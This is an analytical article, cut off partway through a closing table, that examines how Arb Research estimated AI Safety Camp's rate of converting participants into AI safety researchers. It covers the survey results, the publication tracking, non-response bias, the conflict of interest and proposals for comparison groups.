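# How Arb Research assessed the impact of AI Safety Camp

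## The camp, the commission and the choice of what to count

AI Safety Camp is a part-time programme for people who want to start doing AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Participants join a small team, work on one project for a few weeks or months and write up what they find. Linda Linsefors started the first camp in 2018, and by early 2024 was running the programme with a co-founder, Remmelt Ellen, who publishes as Remmelt. That January the consultancy Arb Research released an assessment of the camp. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimated that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000–30,000 per new researcher.

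Early camps met in person, while camps 4 to 6 ran online. By 2024, each project had a research lead who proposed it, wrote its plan and worked on it with the team. Anyone with a plausible project could apply to lead it, even if they were not well known. MATS, by contrast, is a full-time and more selective fellowship that places junior researchers with established mentors.

By late 2023 the organisers counted 8 editions, 74 teams and 251 participants, but they were out of money. Some of their earlier grants had come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and they had frozen $255,000 in case its creditors claimed the money back. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker, had recommended against a grant because few of the proposed projects and research leads seemed promising. The ninth edition went ahead anyway, with 130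 participants on 26 projects and no pay for the organisers. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024) said there would be no tenth edition without new funding. It came out the day after Arb's assessment and cited Arb's cost figure.

The organisers found enough money to continue. They scheduled the camp's 11th edition as a three-month online programme from January to April 2026, and in early 2026 they were raising up to $126,000 for the basic costs of a 12th. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* included the camp among four programmes whose project lists show where the field is training its next researchers.

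### Who did the work and who paid

Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin wrote the assessment, and David Mathers and Patricia Lim collected 24 survey responses and data on the publications and careers of 101 past participants. The organisers commissioned the work. When a reader asked what it cost, Holton declined to give a figure for such projects, and Remmelt then disclosed that the organisers had paid Arb $10,000 out of separate funding.

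In a note marked as an edit, Holton and Yagudin disclose a conflict of interest. Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp and have friends in its community. The note describes Holton's investigation as independent, and Remmelt added that Holton had no connection with the camp, but both directors and both organisers could comment on the text before publication. The overlap goes a little further than the note suggests, since Yagudin is an author as well as a director. Holton and Yagudin also use Leech as their example of a typical researcher among the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, and they quote the organisers' list of jobs held by alumni, which includes the two founders of Arb.

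Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, raised the commission as one of several objections to Remmelt and Linsefors' appeal. Another commenter argued that even evaluators who aim for independence rarely criticise a paying client in public, so readers should discount the findings unless the evaluator has a long record of neutral paid reports. The organisers replied that this was a one-off payment and that Arb had no repeat business to protect. The commenter thought this reduced the concern only slightly, because people feel indebted to whoever has paid them and Arb would go on to work for other clients.

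Linsefors replied that the organisers had asked for an honest evaluation, partly to test their own beliefs, and had not tried to influence the result, though she accepted that outsiders could not know this. She also pointed to two earlier evaluations that the camp had not commissioned. Lucius Bushnaq, an alumnus and donor at the safety organisation Apollo Research, agreed that an independently commissioned report would be better evidence but wondered who would have commissioned one. Remmelt called the conflict of interest a valid concern and advised readers to be sceptical of the report and examine its analysis critically.

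That advice is practical because Arb published its counts and reasoning along with its conclusion. A conflict of interest could do little to distort a tally of publications, but it could more easily affect decisions where the evaluators used discretion, such as whether somebody had "plausibly" changed career because of the camp, or which outcome to measure.

### Why the authors counted new researchers

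Arb set out to estimate the camp's conversion rate, a form of counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the camp. Suppose twenty people attend a camp and six of them later publish AI safety research, but five of those six would have published anyway. The camp's counterfactual impact is one researcher, and its conversion rate is one in twenty. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the camp, so an evaluator has to infer it. Self-selection makes this especially hard, because people who apply to an AI safety camp already lean towards AI safety.

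A camp could do other useful things besides producing researchers. To justify leaving most of them aside, Holton and Yagudin borrow a simple model from growth economics:

Field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

The number of researchers includes everyone capable of taking part in the field. Effort covers things like hours worked per week, and productivity is the quality of what a researcher produces in a given time. Allocation is how well researchers are matched to projects, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The authors observe that only the number of researchers can grow without limit, because a day has only so many hours, a researcher can only become so productive, and allocation cannot exceed 1.

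They support this by quoting the economist Chad Jones, who argues that rising education, rising research intensity and better allocation of talent are "inherently limited and cannot go on forever". Jones is describing semi-endogenous growth models, in which ideas become harder to find as more are found. In these models, long-run growth continues only if the population keeps growing, which increases the number of people looking for ideas.

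This argument is sound for the very long run, but a funder deciding on next year's grants should consider which factor a given sum of money can raise by the largest percentage. Because the four factors multiply, a 2% rise in any of them raises the field's output by 2%. In an imaginary field with 400 researchers and an allocation score of 0.6, adding eight researchers would raise output by 2%, and so would raising the allocation score to 0.612. The ceiling on allocation doesn't affect that choice, because better matching alone could still raise output by two thirds before reaching it. The authors do not estimate how close AI safety is to any of the ceilings.

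Arb's other argument is more important. The camp is short, so it probably cannot permanently change anyone's working hours or skill, but a few weeks may be enough for someone to decide to enter a field. Arb calls this a "0 to 1" effect. The argument seems a reasonable guess for effort and productivity, but it is weaker for allocation, since people can also learn within weeks that a line of work does not suit them. One former participant, commenting as branperr on Remmelt and Linsefors' appeal, found the camp valuable for discovering that policy research was the wrong choice. That person would add nothing to a count of new researchers. Arb itself suggests that the camp gives later funders a signal of who is good, which is also an allocation effect.

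There is also a plainer reason for their choice: effort, productivity and allocation are very hard to measure, and people are easier to count.

### Four assumptions, and what went unmeasured

The estimate depends on four assumptions that the authors state openly:

- More AI safety research is good.
- The camp does no harm to its participants or to the field.
- Established researchers gain nothing from the camp once it is over.
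- Converting new researchers is the camp's most important effect.

Holton and Yagudin concede that the assumption that more research is valuable fails if safety research is ineffective or increases the risk from AI. They do not try to settle this, and an evaluation of one training programme could hardly do so. Elsewhere in the report, they write that producing more researchers will not advance the field if it is short of money and has enough people, which also limits what a funder can learn from a headcount.

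Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, challenged the assumption of no harm. He worried about the stream of projects that Remmelt ran on stopping the development of uncontrollable AI. Most of these involved communication or advocacy, and Barnett feared that poor advocacy could make people in AI safety look careless or uninformed. He also feared that newcomers might not realise how unusual the stream's views were within the field. Remmelt replied that each project had a narrow, carefully chosen scope. Barnett still thought the camp was probably good on balance. Linsefors also mentioned one participant in the previous edition who regretted joining because they would have learned more elsewhere.

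Holton later explained in a comment that, as a general policy, the authors assumed that any effect they could not model or measure well was negligible, to get a more conservative estimate. This works for benefits, because leaving out whatever established researchers gain can only make the camp look worse than it is. But it also sets hard-to-measure harms to zero, which makes the camp look better. Nobody has worked out which omission has the larger effect, so it is unclear whether the estimate is conservative overall.

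The most important omission is research quality, because Holton and Yagudin decided not to judge any research done during or after the camp. They point out that the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) may have no solution, and that it is often unclear whether a piece of work contributes more to safety or to making AI more capable. They instead used simpler measures, such as the number of publications, which they call flawed. They also report some other outcomes, including about $600,000 in outside grants to follow-on projects, but don't include them in the conversion rate. They say that assessing the new researchers' quality could change their tentative view that creating researchers this way is slightly more valuable than funding a typical project. The first item on their list of further work is to assess research quality directly.

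### Objections to a headcount

Kwa's main complaint about the outcome follows from that gap. Impact in research is heavy-tailed, meaning a few people account for most of it, so Kwa would rather measure the total value of the research that alumni go on to produce. Suppose a camp converts ten people, and one of them does work worth fifty times as much as each of the others'. That person accounts for about 85% of the value. A camp that converted ten people but had nobody like that would get the same score.

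Linsefors agreed that this matters. She replied that the camp has some very successful alumni, but that she was less sure how far they would have succeeded without it, and that she had asked Arb to interview them for a second report. She is right to have this doubt, because the most able people are also the most likely to find another way into the field. The alumni who add most to the total may therefore be the ones for whom the camp made the least difference. Bushnaq appears to be one exception. Of the respondents who called the camp pivotal, Bushnaq seemed to Holton and Yagudin to be the most impactful, and Bushnaq has written that without the camp there was a good chance of never becoming a safety researcher.

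The research itself is hard to measure. Kwa looked quickly through a list of papers from camp projects and found only two from 2022 or later, neither at a top conference. Bushnaq replied that the list had only eight papers going back to the first camp, so the rate had barely dropped, and that paper counts are a poor guide to a programme's effectiveness anyway. Linsefors added that the list left out everything alumni had published after their projects ended, which she expects to hold most of the value. Kwa had also suggested counting that later work but did not have time to do it. The objection to the headcount therefore stands, but no one in the exchange offered a better number.

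Ryan Kidd of MATS questioned the emphasis on conversion. MATS believes much of its own impact comes from speeding up people who might have entered AI safety anyway but would have taken far longer to become competent. Arb's measure doesn't count this effect. It would count one new researcher if a camp led someone to join the field and stay for ten years, but none if a programme brought ten people into the field a year early, though both would add about ten years of research.

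How much this matters for AI Safety Camp depends on who attends. Kidd's organisation recommends that applicants first complete an introductory course, so most of them are already on their way into the field. Linsefors replied that camp participants are at all sorts of stages. Kidd had said that MATS scholars would otherwise apply for funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor, and Linsefors called this very much the wrong comparison for the camp. Some of the camp's alumni clearly do fit Kidd's description, though. Ariel Gil, whose organisation AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, guessed in a testimonial that full-time work in the field would otherwise have come at least a year later. The organisers picked that testimonial for a fundraising page, so it is evidence that the camp sometimes speeds people up, but not of how often. Holton accepted Kidd's point and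 hoped to model how a funder should divide money between conversion and acceleration.

Kidd also objected to leaving out the camp's role in developing research leads. He believes the size of the field is limited mostly by the supply of people who can define and run a useful project, especially with so many competent software engineers arriving. Several MATS alumni credit the camp with helping them learn to do this, and Linsefors had heard the same from several research leads in the latest cohort. In an invitation to prospective leads for a later edition, AI Safety Camp accepts completion of a previous camp as enough research experience to run a project, so some of its participants can become its next leads.

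Holton called this a good idea for a follow-up and said it would need a model of how students and mentors together produce research. Such a model might change how much each researcher counts as well as the size of the estimate, because Arb's formula counts every researcher the same. If Kidd is right about the shortage, one new research lead may allow several other people to do useful work, while one more junior researcher may only add to the number waiting for a project. Arb would then mostly be counting the kind of researcher the field already has plenty of.

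## What the survey asked and what 24 answers can show

To find out whether the camp changed people's careers, Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from every edition and received 24 responses. They put the total number of past participants at 249, two fewer than the organisers' count, so 9.6% answered. They do not say how many people they contacted or whether they sent reminders. If the survey reached only half of the alumni, the response rate among those people was closer to 20%.

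Before the results came out, Remmelt commented on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the organisers' fundraising page, inviting alumni to report setbacks and bad experiences. Remmelt hoped Arb's survey would give a fuller picture of these. To encourage honest answers, Arb promised not to share anyone's anecdotes without permission and published only common themes. This may well make people franker, especially in a small field where many of them know the organisers, but it leaves readers with tallies and very little detail about individual experiences.

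### The questions

Arb did not publish the questionnaire. Holton and Yagudin explain that it was meant to establish how involved people were in AI safety before and after the camp, and to find things the camp could improve. Only three questions are public, because they appear as chart titles (AISC is the camp's abbreviation):

- "Is your current work and/or side-projects related to AI safety?"
- "How valuable was AISC for your career?"
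- "How valuable was AISC for developing research relevant skills and understanding AI safety?"

Respondents answered the two questions about value on a scale from 1 ("not valuable at all") to 5 (the camp had greatly helped). The scale had no option for harm, so someone whose career the camp had set back could only give it a 1. The last question also covered both AI safety and doing research, so a participant who learned a lot about the first but little about the second would have had trouble choosing a number.

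None of these questions asks what the respondent would have done without the camp. Arb's most important survey result is the number of people who called the camp "pivotal", but the wording of the question behind that result is not public. Respondents may have picked "pivotal" from a list, or Arb may have sorted free-text answers into categories. Sorting the answers would require more judgment from Arb, which matters more than usual given its conflict of interest.

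### The results

| Result | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Called the camp pivotal in starting alignment research | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| Called it a nudge in a direction they were already heading | 8 of 24 | 33.3% |
| Worked on AI safety or had side projects in it | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Listed their camp work on later applications | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Said the camp greatly helped their career | 7 of 23 | 30% |

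The first two rows account for half of the respondents, and Arb does not report how the other 12 described the camp's role. Of the seven people who were not working on AI safety, one had left the field and one still hoped to enter it. Holton and Yagudin do not discuss the other five.

More people said the camp had greatly helped their career than called it pivotal. The two claims differ because a programme can be very useful to someone who would have become a researcher anyway. The number who listed a camp project in applications is weaker evidence still. Arb asked about applications because it could not tell whether a project had led to a job. But applicants lose nothing by listing a project, and only 2 of the 14 who did so thought it had been crucial to getting grants or safety jobs.

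The median respondent had interacted with five other camp members since the camp ended, and several had interacted with 10 to 15. Two respondents had started AI safety collaborations with people they met there, on topics unrelated to their camp projects. The written comments were mostly positive, and the few complaints were about disappointing projects and how teams were organised.

The main result is also reported inconsistently. Holton and Yagudin calculate their rates from four pivotal respondents but later refer to five, one of whom was Arb's co-founder, Gavin Leech. They may have left Leech out of the calculation, but they do not say so. With five, the share rises from 16.7% to 20.8%. Since a single answer changes the result by four percentage points, its exact value deserves little weight.

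### The people who did not answer

Even the lower share, 16.7%, is well above the 5–10% conversion rate that Arb settled on. Holton and Yagudin think the survey figure is too high because of non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. For a cautious estimate, they assume that the camp converted none of the people who didn't answer, which gives 4 conversions among 249 participants, or 1.6%.

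The choice between 1.6% and 16.7% depends entirely on 225 people about whom the survey has no information. Arb did not work through the cases in between, but its figures are enough to do so. If the camp converted a share *r* of the people who did not answer, then:

Overall conversion rate = (4 + 225*r*) ÷ 249

For the overall rate to fall within Arb's range of 5% to 10%, *r* has to be between about 3.8% and 9.3%, which means roughly 8 to 21 further conversions among the people who did not answer.

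The same numbers show how strong the bias would have to be. If the overall rate was 10%, the camp converted about 25 people, of whom four (16%) answered, compared with 9% of everyone else. If it was 5%, the camp converted about 12 people, of whom a third answered, compared with 8% of everyone else. So a rate of 5% to 10% fits the survey if converted participants were about two to four times as likely to answer as other people, which is quite believable. The 1.6% figure requires a much more extreme bias, with every converted participant answering but only 8% of the others.

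Arb Research argues that the survey's conversion rate is too high because surveys tend to attract both very positive and very negative responses. This follows only if converted participants were more likely to respond than all other participants taken together. Extra responses from unhappy participants would lower the rate, since the camp presumably converted few of them.

Suppose a camp has 200 alumni, of whom 20 were converted, 20 were disappointed and 160 thought it was fine. If 30% of the converted and 30% of the disappointed answer a survey, but only 10% of the rest do, the survey gets 28 responses, 6 of them from converted people. That is 21%, about twice the true rate of 10%, so attracting both extremes can inflate the result. If the converted people are instead busy with their new jobs and only 5% of them answer, the survey gets 23 responses, one of them from a converted person, and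 the result is 4%.

Arb is probably right about the direction of the bias. People who still work in AI safety are easier to find and have more reason to do the camp a favour. Very few respondents reported a bad experience, so if the survey did attract people with extreme experiences, those experiences seem to have been mostly positive. But Arb offers no evidence on how large the bias was. It also collected publication records for 101 participants, so it could have checked whether the survey respondents in that group were more successful than the rest.

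Even if the 24 respondents were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for 4 out of 24, a standard uncertainty range for a proportion from a small sample, would run from about 7% to 36%. That range only accounts for chance, so non-response adds further uncertainty. Arb warns that its samples are small but gives no interval.

### Whether alumni know what changed their careers

The 1.6% figure is not a strict lower bound, although Holton and Yagudin call the assumption behind it conservative. The assumption is conservative about the people who did not answer, but the figure still relies on four people's judgment that the camp was pivotal for them. If two of them would have entered the field anyway, the figure falls to 0.8%. The calculation also leaves out anyone the camp put off a research career they would otherwise have had.

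People can also give a programme too little credit. The eight who described the camp as a nudge believed they were already heading towards safety research, but many people who plan a career change never make it. If all eight count as conversions and nobody outside the survey does, the rate is 12 of 249, or 4.8%. That is just below Arb's range, so the range depends on conversions among people who did not answer.

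Some alumni have explained their reasoning in public, which makes their claims easier to judge. Lucius Bushnaq, for example, wrote on the organisers' fundraising page that he knew of no other formal programme, then or since, that could have replaced the camp as a way into AI safety. This is more informative than the word "pivotal", though it does not rule out less formal routes such as independent study.

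Another alumnus, commenting on Arb's assessment, also credited the camp with their start in alignment. They had just left a job and spent four months learning and working on their camp project while taking an introductory AI safety course. They then did two rounds of MATS and about a year of independent research. Someone with that much time and motivation might have got into alignment through the course and MATS alone. Linda Linsefors agreed that credit is hard to divide when someone has attended several programmes. The organisers had asked Arb to ask alumni about this, and she expected the answers in Arb's second report. Those would add detail but would still be self-reported.

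Bushnaq, in the comments on Remmelt and Linsefors' appeal, was not surprised by the survey's findings. Bushnaq wrote that Arb had mostly asked alumni what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now, and that colleagues who had attended said the same good things about it. But those colleagues all stayed in the field, so they might praise the camp just as warmly whether it had converted 2% of its participants or 20%.

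### Other attempts to ask participants

Two years before Arb's assessment, Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed an unstated number of participants and mentors and wrote up the results in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022). Steiner had expected the camp's main value to be helping people signal their skills to employers. After the interviews, Steiner put testing one's fit for the work first, at 35% of the value, with signalling at 30% and the research itself at 15%. Remmelt replied that these weights matched the organisers' experience of the first five camps, but that personal connections had also mattered a lot to some alumni's careers.

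The interviews help explain why twice as many of Arb's respondents chose "nudge" as chose "pivotal". Steiner found the camp full of people who had already spent a year or more thinking about alignment. Attending made research feel "more real" to them and strengthened their belief that they could contribute. An alumnus commenting on Arb's assessment called a similar effect a "hero licence", meaning encouragement and reduced uncertainty, and guessed that perhaps a quarter of their cohort had needed it. Steiner also warned that this growing commitment was hard to separate from self-selection.

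In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 responses, more than Arb did. Its higher response rate, 46%, makes the results much less sensitive to the people who did not answer. Among respondents, 78% were working on alignment or AI control. If none of the non-respondents were, the share among all alumni surveyed would be about 36%. Under the same assumption, the camp's share of people working on AI safety would drop from 71% to 7%.

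MATS also asked more specific questions about cause. Alumni could report that an outcome would possibly or probably not have happened without the programme, that it happened sooner, or that its quality was higher. For publications, 78% chose "possibly" or "probably", while 10% said that MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months. MATS also asked about negative effects. One person, whom Arb would have counted as a success, answered that they would probably not have gone into technical research without the programme and were unsure whether this was good.

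Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes including MATS and the camp, criticises MATS for counting "possibly" and "probably" answers together. Thomas-Walters also notes that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, whatever they say about the programme's influence. None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison group, and only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

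Self-reports can also give two programmes full credit for the same thing. Marius Hobbhahn, an alumnus of both MATS and the camp, told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Respondents to Arb's survey named Apollo among the projects they had pursued with people from the camp. Both accounts may be true, since an organisation can depend on two earlier programmes, but an evaluator who adds up the two programmes' impacts would count Apollo twice.

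MATS ran another alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned document on a website separate from MATS's own, analyzes 106 of them. Its use of applications and mentor evaluations suggests that the author had access to MATS's internal records. It gives no response rate and warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part, so the results are best treated as an upper bound. The figures are less useful than this warning because the text and tables are inconsistent. According to the text, alumni credited MATS with better skills less often than with connections or a stronger CV, but in the table skills come first, with 32 mentions, compared with 30 for a stronger CV and 24 for connections.

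## Tracking 101 participants through their publications

Four of the 24 people who answered Arb's survey called the camp pivotal. To avoid non-response bias, Holton and Yagudin also looked up 101 people from camps 4 to 6, whether or not they had replied, and compared their involvement in AI safety research before and after the camp. The data would still cover anyone who had lost interest in the field and ignored the survey, and participants didn't have to judge what had changed their own careers.

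Holton and Yagudin chose these camps because participants had had enough time to publish and all three ran online, which should reduce differences in location and organisation. Holton added in a comment that the earlier, in-person camps had probably drawn people who were already more interested in AI safety, since the field was more obscure then, and had also selected people by where they lived. For these reasons, Holton trusted the tracking data more.

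The three camps were less alike than this suggests, judging by the statistics that AI Safety Camp keeps on its editions:

| Camp | Dates | Applied | Accepted | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1–10 May 2020 | 36 | 32 | 24 |
| 5 | 23 January–30 May 2021 | 39 | 23 | 22 |
| 6 | 15 January–5 June 2022 | 229 | 49 | 45 |
| Total | | 304 | 104 | 91 |

Camp 4 was a ten-day event that the organisers moved online from Toronto, while the other two lasted more than four months. Camp 4 accepted 89% of its applicants and camp 6 only 21%. About half of the participants came from camp 6. These participants had at most 19 months to publish something new before Arb's assessment came out. The count probably misses some people who published later, since they may have had to find a position and finish a project first.

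Neither total matches Arb's 101. In its cost estimate, Arb counts 32 participants in camp 4, which is the number accepted, so it may have worked from lists of accepted applicants. If so, at least ten of the 101 never attended. This would make little difference to the results, because removing ten people with no relevant publications would raise Arb's main figure from 7.9% to 8.8%.

### From 101 people to 21, and from 21 to 8

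Arb started with a publication rule, which works as follows:

1. Exclude anyone who had published before the camp.
2. Of the people who remain, keep those with at least one publication on AI or AI safety after the camp.
3. When looking for that publication, ignore the camp project and any follow-on work from it.

Ignoring camp projects makes sense because everyone at the camp works on one. A paper about a camp project shows that the team finished it, but not that its members stayed in the field.

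The rule left 21 of the 101, or 20.8%. Holton and Yagudin call this the optimistic figure, since it credits the camp with all 21. For a more conservative estimate, they removed those who already had research experience in AI or related fields. They ended up with 8 people, or 7.9%, who "plausibly changed their career trajectory" towards AI safety after attending.

This experience filter removed 13 people and depends much more on judgment than the publication rule does. Holton and Yagudin publish no scoring guide and do not mention having a second person classify the same careers. Two raters could easily disagree about whether a mathematics student with one summer of statistics research has experience in a related field. Each person changes the rate by about one percentage point, so dropping two of the remaining eight would lower it to 5.9%, and restoring three of the 13 would raise it to 10.9%.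 Adding a second rater would have taken little work and shown how many of the 21 were borderline.

Holton's initial scepticism is somewhat reassuring, given Arb's conflict of interest. Holton had expected nearly all participants to be on a path into AI safety already, and was surprised to find several clear examples of people who changed direction.

Arb gives no margin of error for either figure. Applying the Wilson method to its counts gives a 95% interval of about 14–30% for 21 out of 101, and about 4–15% for 8 out of 101. These intervals assume that Arb classified everyone correctly.

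Holton and Yagudin name two of the eight. They considered Fabien Roger representative of the new researchers and Alex Mallen the most impactful. In early 2024, Roger was at the safety organisation Redwood Research and Mallen was at the AI research group EleutherAI. Holton and Yagudin do not explain why the camp was a plausible cause in either case, and they say nothing about the other six.

Sorting people into converted and not converted also hides how uncertain each case is. Suppose each of the eight had a 60% chance of being a true conversion, and each of the 13 whom Arb removed had a 20% chance. The expected number of conversions is then 4.8 + 2.6 = 7.4, close to Arb's eight. With chances of 30% and 5%, it falls to about 3. Arb's total can therefore be roughly right even if Arb misjudged several people, but only if by "plausibly" Arb means a fairly high chance.

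### Whom the count leaves out and whom it wrongly includes

Using wider criteria, Holton and Yagudin also found that 67 of the 101 participants (66.3%) had written something about AI or AI safety, including posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers share their work. Of these 67, 48 had a publication in AI or AI safety. The assessment gives this as 48.5% of all participants, but 48 out of 101 is 47.5%. Since 49 people would be 48.5%, either the count or the percentage could be wrong.

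The gap between 67 and 48 suggests that Arb did not count a forum post as a publication. If its publication rule used the same definition, the rule is a poor fit for this group. AI Safety Camp's own list of outputs has about 30 entries for camps 4 to 6. Only two are papers, while most of the others are blog posts and a few are software. Someone who kept working this way after the camp could become a full-time safety researcher without ever meeting Arb's rule.

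The rule also misses people whose jobs do not involve publishing. Rai (Michael) Pokorny, for example, was a software engineer at Google before the camp and later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team. Holton and Yagudin say the camp probably played a smaller part in Pokorny's move, but an engineer who made the same move entirely because of the camp would not count either unless they published. The rule also misses policy staff who do not publish. Marcel Mir, a law graduate who joined camp 9, called it a "gate into AI governance" and was about to start a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels. Mir's camp was too recent for Arb to track, but Arb could easily have missed similar people at earlier camps.

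The method also leaves out experienced researchers who switched fields. If the camp persuaded a machine learning researcher with several papers to work on safety, that would count as a conversion by Arb's definition, and it would be valuable because the person could start useful work quickly. But the publication rule excludes anyone with earlier papers. Holton and Yagudin do not make clear whether this means papers on any subject or only on AI, though the experience filter would exclude this researcher either way.

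Ignoring follow-on work creates a similar problem, because people continue the projects that go best. Lucius Bushnaq worked on modularity in neural networks at camp 6, got funding to continue, and later said this research still influenced the work at Apollo Research. Bushnaq credits the camp with getting them into the field, but the 21 would not include any paper that Arb considered part of the same project. Holton and Yagudin do not say whether Bushnaq is one of the eight.

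Other errors inflate the count. A student about to begin a PhD in machine learning would probably have published within a few years anyway. The publication rule also accepts papers on any AI topic, such as making image recognition faster. The experience filter should exclude some of these cases, since Arb was looking for a change of direction towards safety. But it does little about students, because people with the least research experience are often about to publish for the first time.

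### The organisers' own records

The organisers also track alumni jobs, grants and research outputs. Their records cover things that Arb's rule leaves out, but they depend on what the organisers hear about. *Funding case AI Safety Camp* put grants to follow-on projects at $613,000, which is presumably the source of Arb's figure of about $600,000. Bushnaq commented that a $125,000 LTFF grant to the modularity project seemed to be missing. Remmelt had also missed two of the four alumni known to be working at Apollo and, after checking alumni's LinkedIn profiles, found that there were six.

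LinkedIn has gaps too. Chris Clay used it to study the careers of more than 600 alumni of other AI safety programmes, and *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* warns that the data covers only people who listed their fellowship there. People were also less likely to list less competitive programmes, which would be a problem for anyone using LinkedIn to track AI Safety Camp participants.

By early 2025, AI Safety Camp was reporting 43 alumni jobs, 10 organisations founded by alumni and $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp. The itemised grants add up to about $1.38 million, but they are unevenly spread. One policy project from camp 8 received $594,000. Another $305,000 went to a camp 7 project that Remmelt appears to lead, so that grant is weak evidence about newcomers. Projects from the three camps that Arb tracked received only $189,000, and two thirds of that was the grant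 Bushnaq had pointed out.

The job total is harder to check. The list has 29 entries labelled as jobs, or at least 45 if founders count, and it also includes internships and a contract. The organisers also list a job at OpenAI, but write on the same page that they consider positions there net negative.

Even perfect records would show only what alumni did after the camp, not what they would have done without it. Thomas-Walters points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that a job placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. Otherwise, the organisers can add one to their total, but the field has gained nobody. The same applies to grants if the funder would have given the money to another safety project. Arb's tracking also has this limitation, because it looks only at the camp's participants.

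The organisers sometimes consider what participants would have done without the camp. Their list of outputs credits a camp 4 team with a series of posts on goal-directedness, but they note beside it that one member, Adam Shimi, was already focused on the subject and would probably have written about as much anyway. Arb had to make the same judgment about all 21 people, and an outside evaluator working from a list of publications could not know them nearly as well as the organisers knew Shimi.

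### Self-selection and the missing comparison group

Holton and Yagudin list self-selection as the first potential issue with their estimate, since someone who starts publishing after the camp might have entered the field without it.

Comparing people before and after the camp cannot solve this. Everyone who passes the publication rule starts with no publications, so the count can only go up. Suppose 100 students are interested in AI but have never published or heard of the camp. If 15 of them publish an AI paper over the next three years, Arb's rule would give a rate of 15%, even though none of them attended the camp.

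What the evaluator needs to know is how many participants would have published anyway. Assuming the camp discouraged nobody who would otherwise have published, the relationship is:

Conversion rate = share who first published after the camp − share who would have done so anyway

The first share is 20.8%, so a conversion rate of 5% to 10% requires the second to be about 11% to 16%. Arb's estimate therefore implies that 11 to 16 of the 101 participants would have started publishing without the camp. That seems reasonable for a group of young people with technical backgrounds, but Arb reached its estimate by judging individual careers. An evaluator could measure that number with a comparison group.

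Thomas-Walters suggests using applicants who narrowly missed out as a comparison group. Selection is imprecise, so people slightly below the cutoff should be much like those slightly above it. As evidence of this imprecision, Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers was initially rated below average. If accepted applicants do clearly better than those who narrowly missed out, the programme is a likely reason. Where applicants have numerical scores, an evaluator can use a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a jump in outcomes at the cutoff.

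The proposed outcomes are full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the decision and, as a secondary measure, publication. An evaluator could find both in public records, so Arb could have searched for rejected applicants as it did for participants. This raises a privacy issue, because people applied to a programme, not a study. Thomas-Walters recommends getting fresh consent or documenting a legitimate interest, and never reporting on individuals. A commenter also suggested that whoever classifies the careers should not know who attended, which would help with "plausibly" judgments like Arb's.

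The main difficulty with the tracked camps is that they rejected few applicants. Camp 4 turned away only four people and camp 5 only 16, so Thomas-Walters's statement that all 17 programmes in the audit reject a large majority of applicants isn't true of AI Safety Camp's early online editions. Camp 6 is more promising because it interviewed 81 people and accepted 49, leaving about 32 who were interviewed but not accepted. If 10 of the 49 and 4 of the 32 later published for the first time, the difference would be about 8 percentage points, close to Arb's estimate, but the 95% interval would run from roughly −8 to +24 points. A comparison that small could not distinguish the effect Arb estimates from no effect.

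Camps 6, 8 and 10 together accepted about 300 applicants and interviewed roughly 150 others they did not accept. Combining these editions would narrow the interval to about 1 to 15 points, assuming the same rates as in the example. However, research leads have chosen their own team members since camp 8, so there is no single cutoff, and someone one lead rejected might have been another's first choice. Thomas-Walters similarly recommends pooling data across programmes, because most are too small to study alone.

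A near-miss study would also leave out the strongest applicants, because it compares people close to the admission cutoff. One commenter, who had worked with the training programme ML4Good, said that it runs mostly for its best three participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. When a different commenter raised the same concern, Thomas-Walters answered that a programme may make more difference to marginal applicants, since the strongest are the most likely to get into AI safety anyway. That is plausible but untested. The study would still help a funder decide whether to pay for more places, but it would be less useful for deciding whether the camp should exist.

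Rejected applicants may also join another programme or reapply to the camp, so the comparison would measure how much the camp adds beyond those alternatives. This is the right comparison for a funder if the alternatives would still have had room for the camp's participants.

Several commenters on the audit wanted to go further and choose among the best applicants by lottery. Ryan Kidd objected that this would not work for MATS, because its mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing whom they work with, and a worse match would waste their time. The camp's research leads might object too, but looking up past applicants would not change how anyone selects people.

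None of the 17 programmes had a comparison group or had specified its outcome measures before a cohort began. Thomas-Walters nevertheless singles out AI Safety Camp as the only one that commissioned an external assessment and published it in full, including the least flattering estimate. Kidd suggested that the camp did this because its fundraising was going badly, while better-funded programmes had little incentive to. Kidd added that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail but not published the results. If that is right, funders may have evidence of their own, though outsiders cannot examine it the way they can examine Arb's count of 8 in 101.

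## From the counts to a conversion rate and a cost per researcher

Arb's survey and publication search produced four candidate conversion rates, the highest of them 13 times the lowest:

| Rate | Count behind it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 20.8% | 21 of 101 tracked participants first published on AI or AI safety after the camp | None of the 21 would have published otherwise |
| 16.7% | 4 of 24 survey respondents called the camp pivotal | The camp converted non-respondents just as often |
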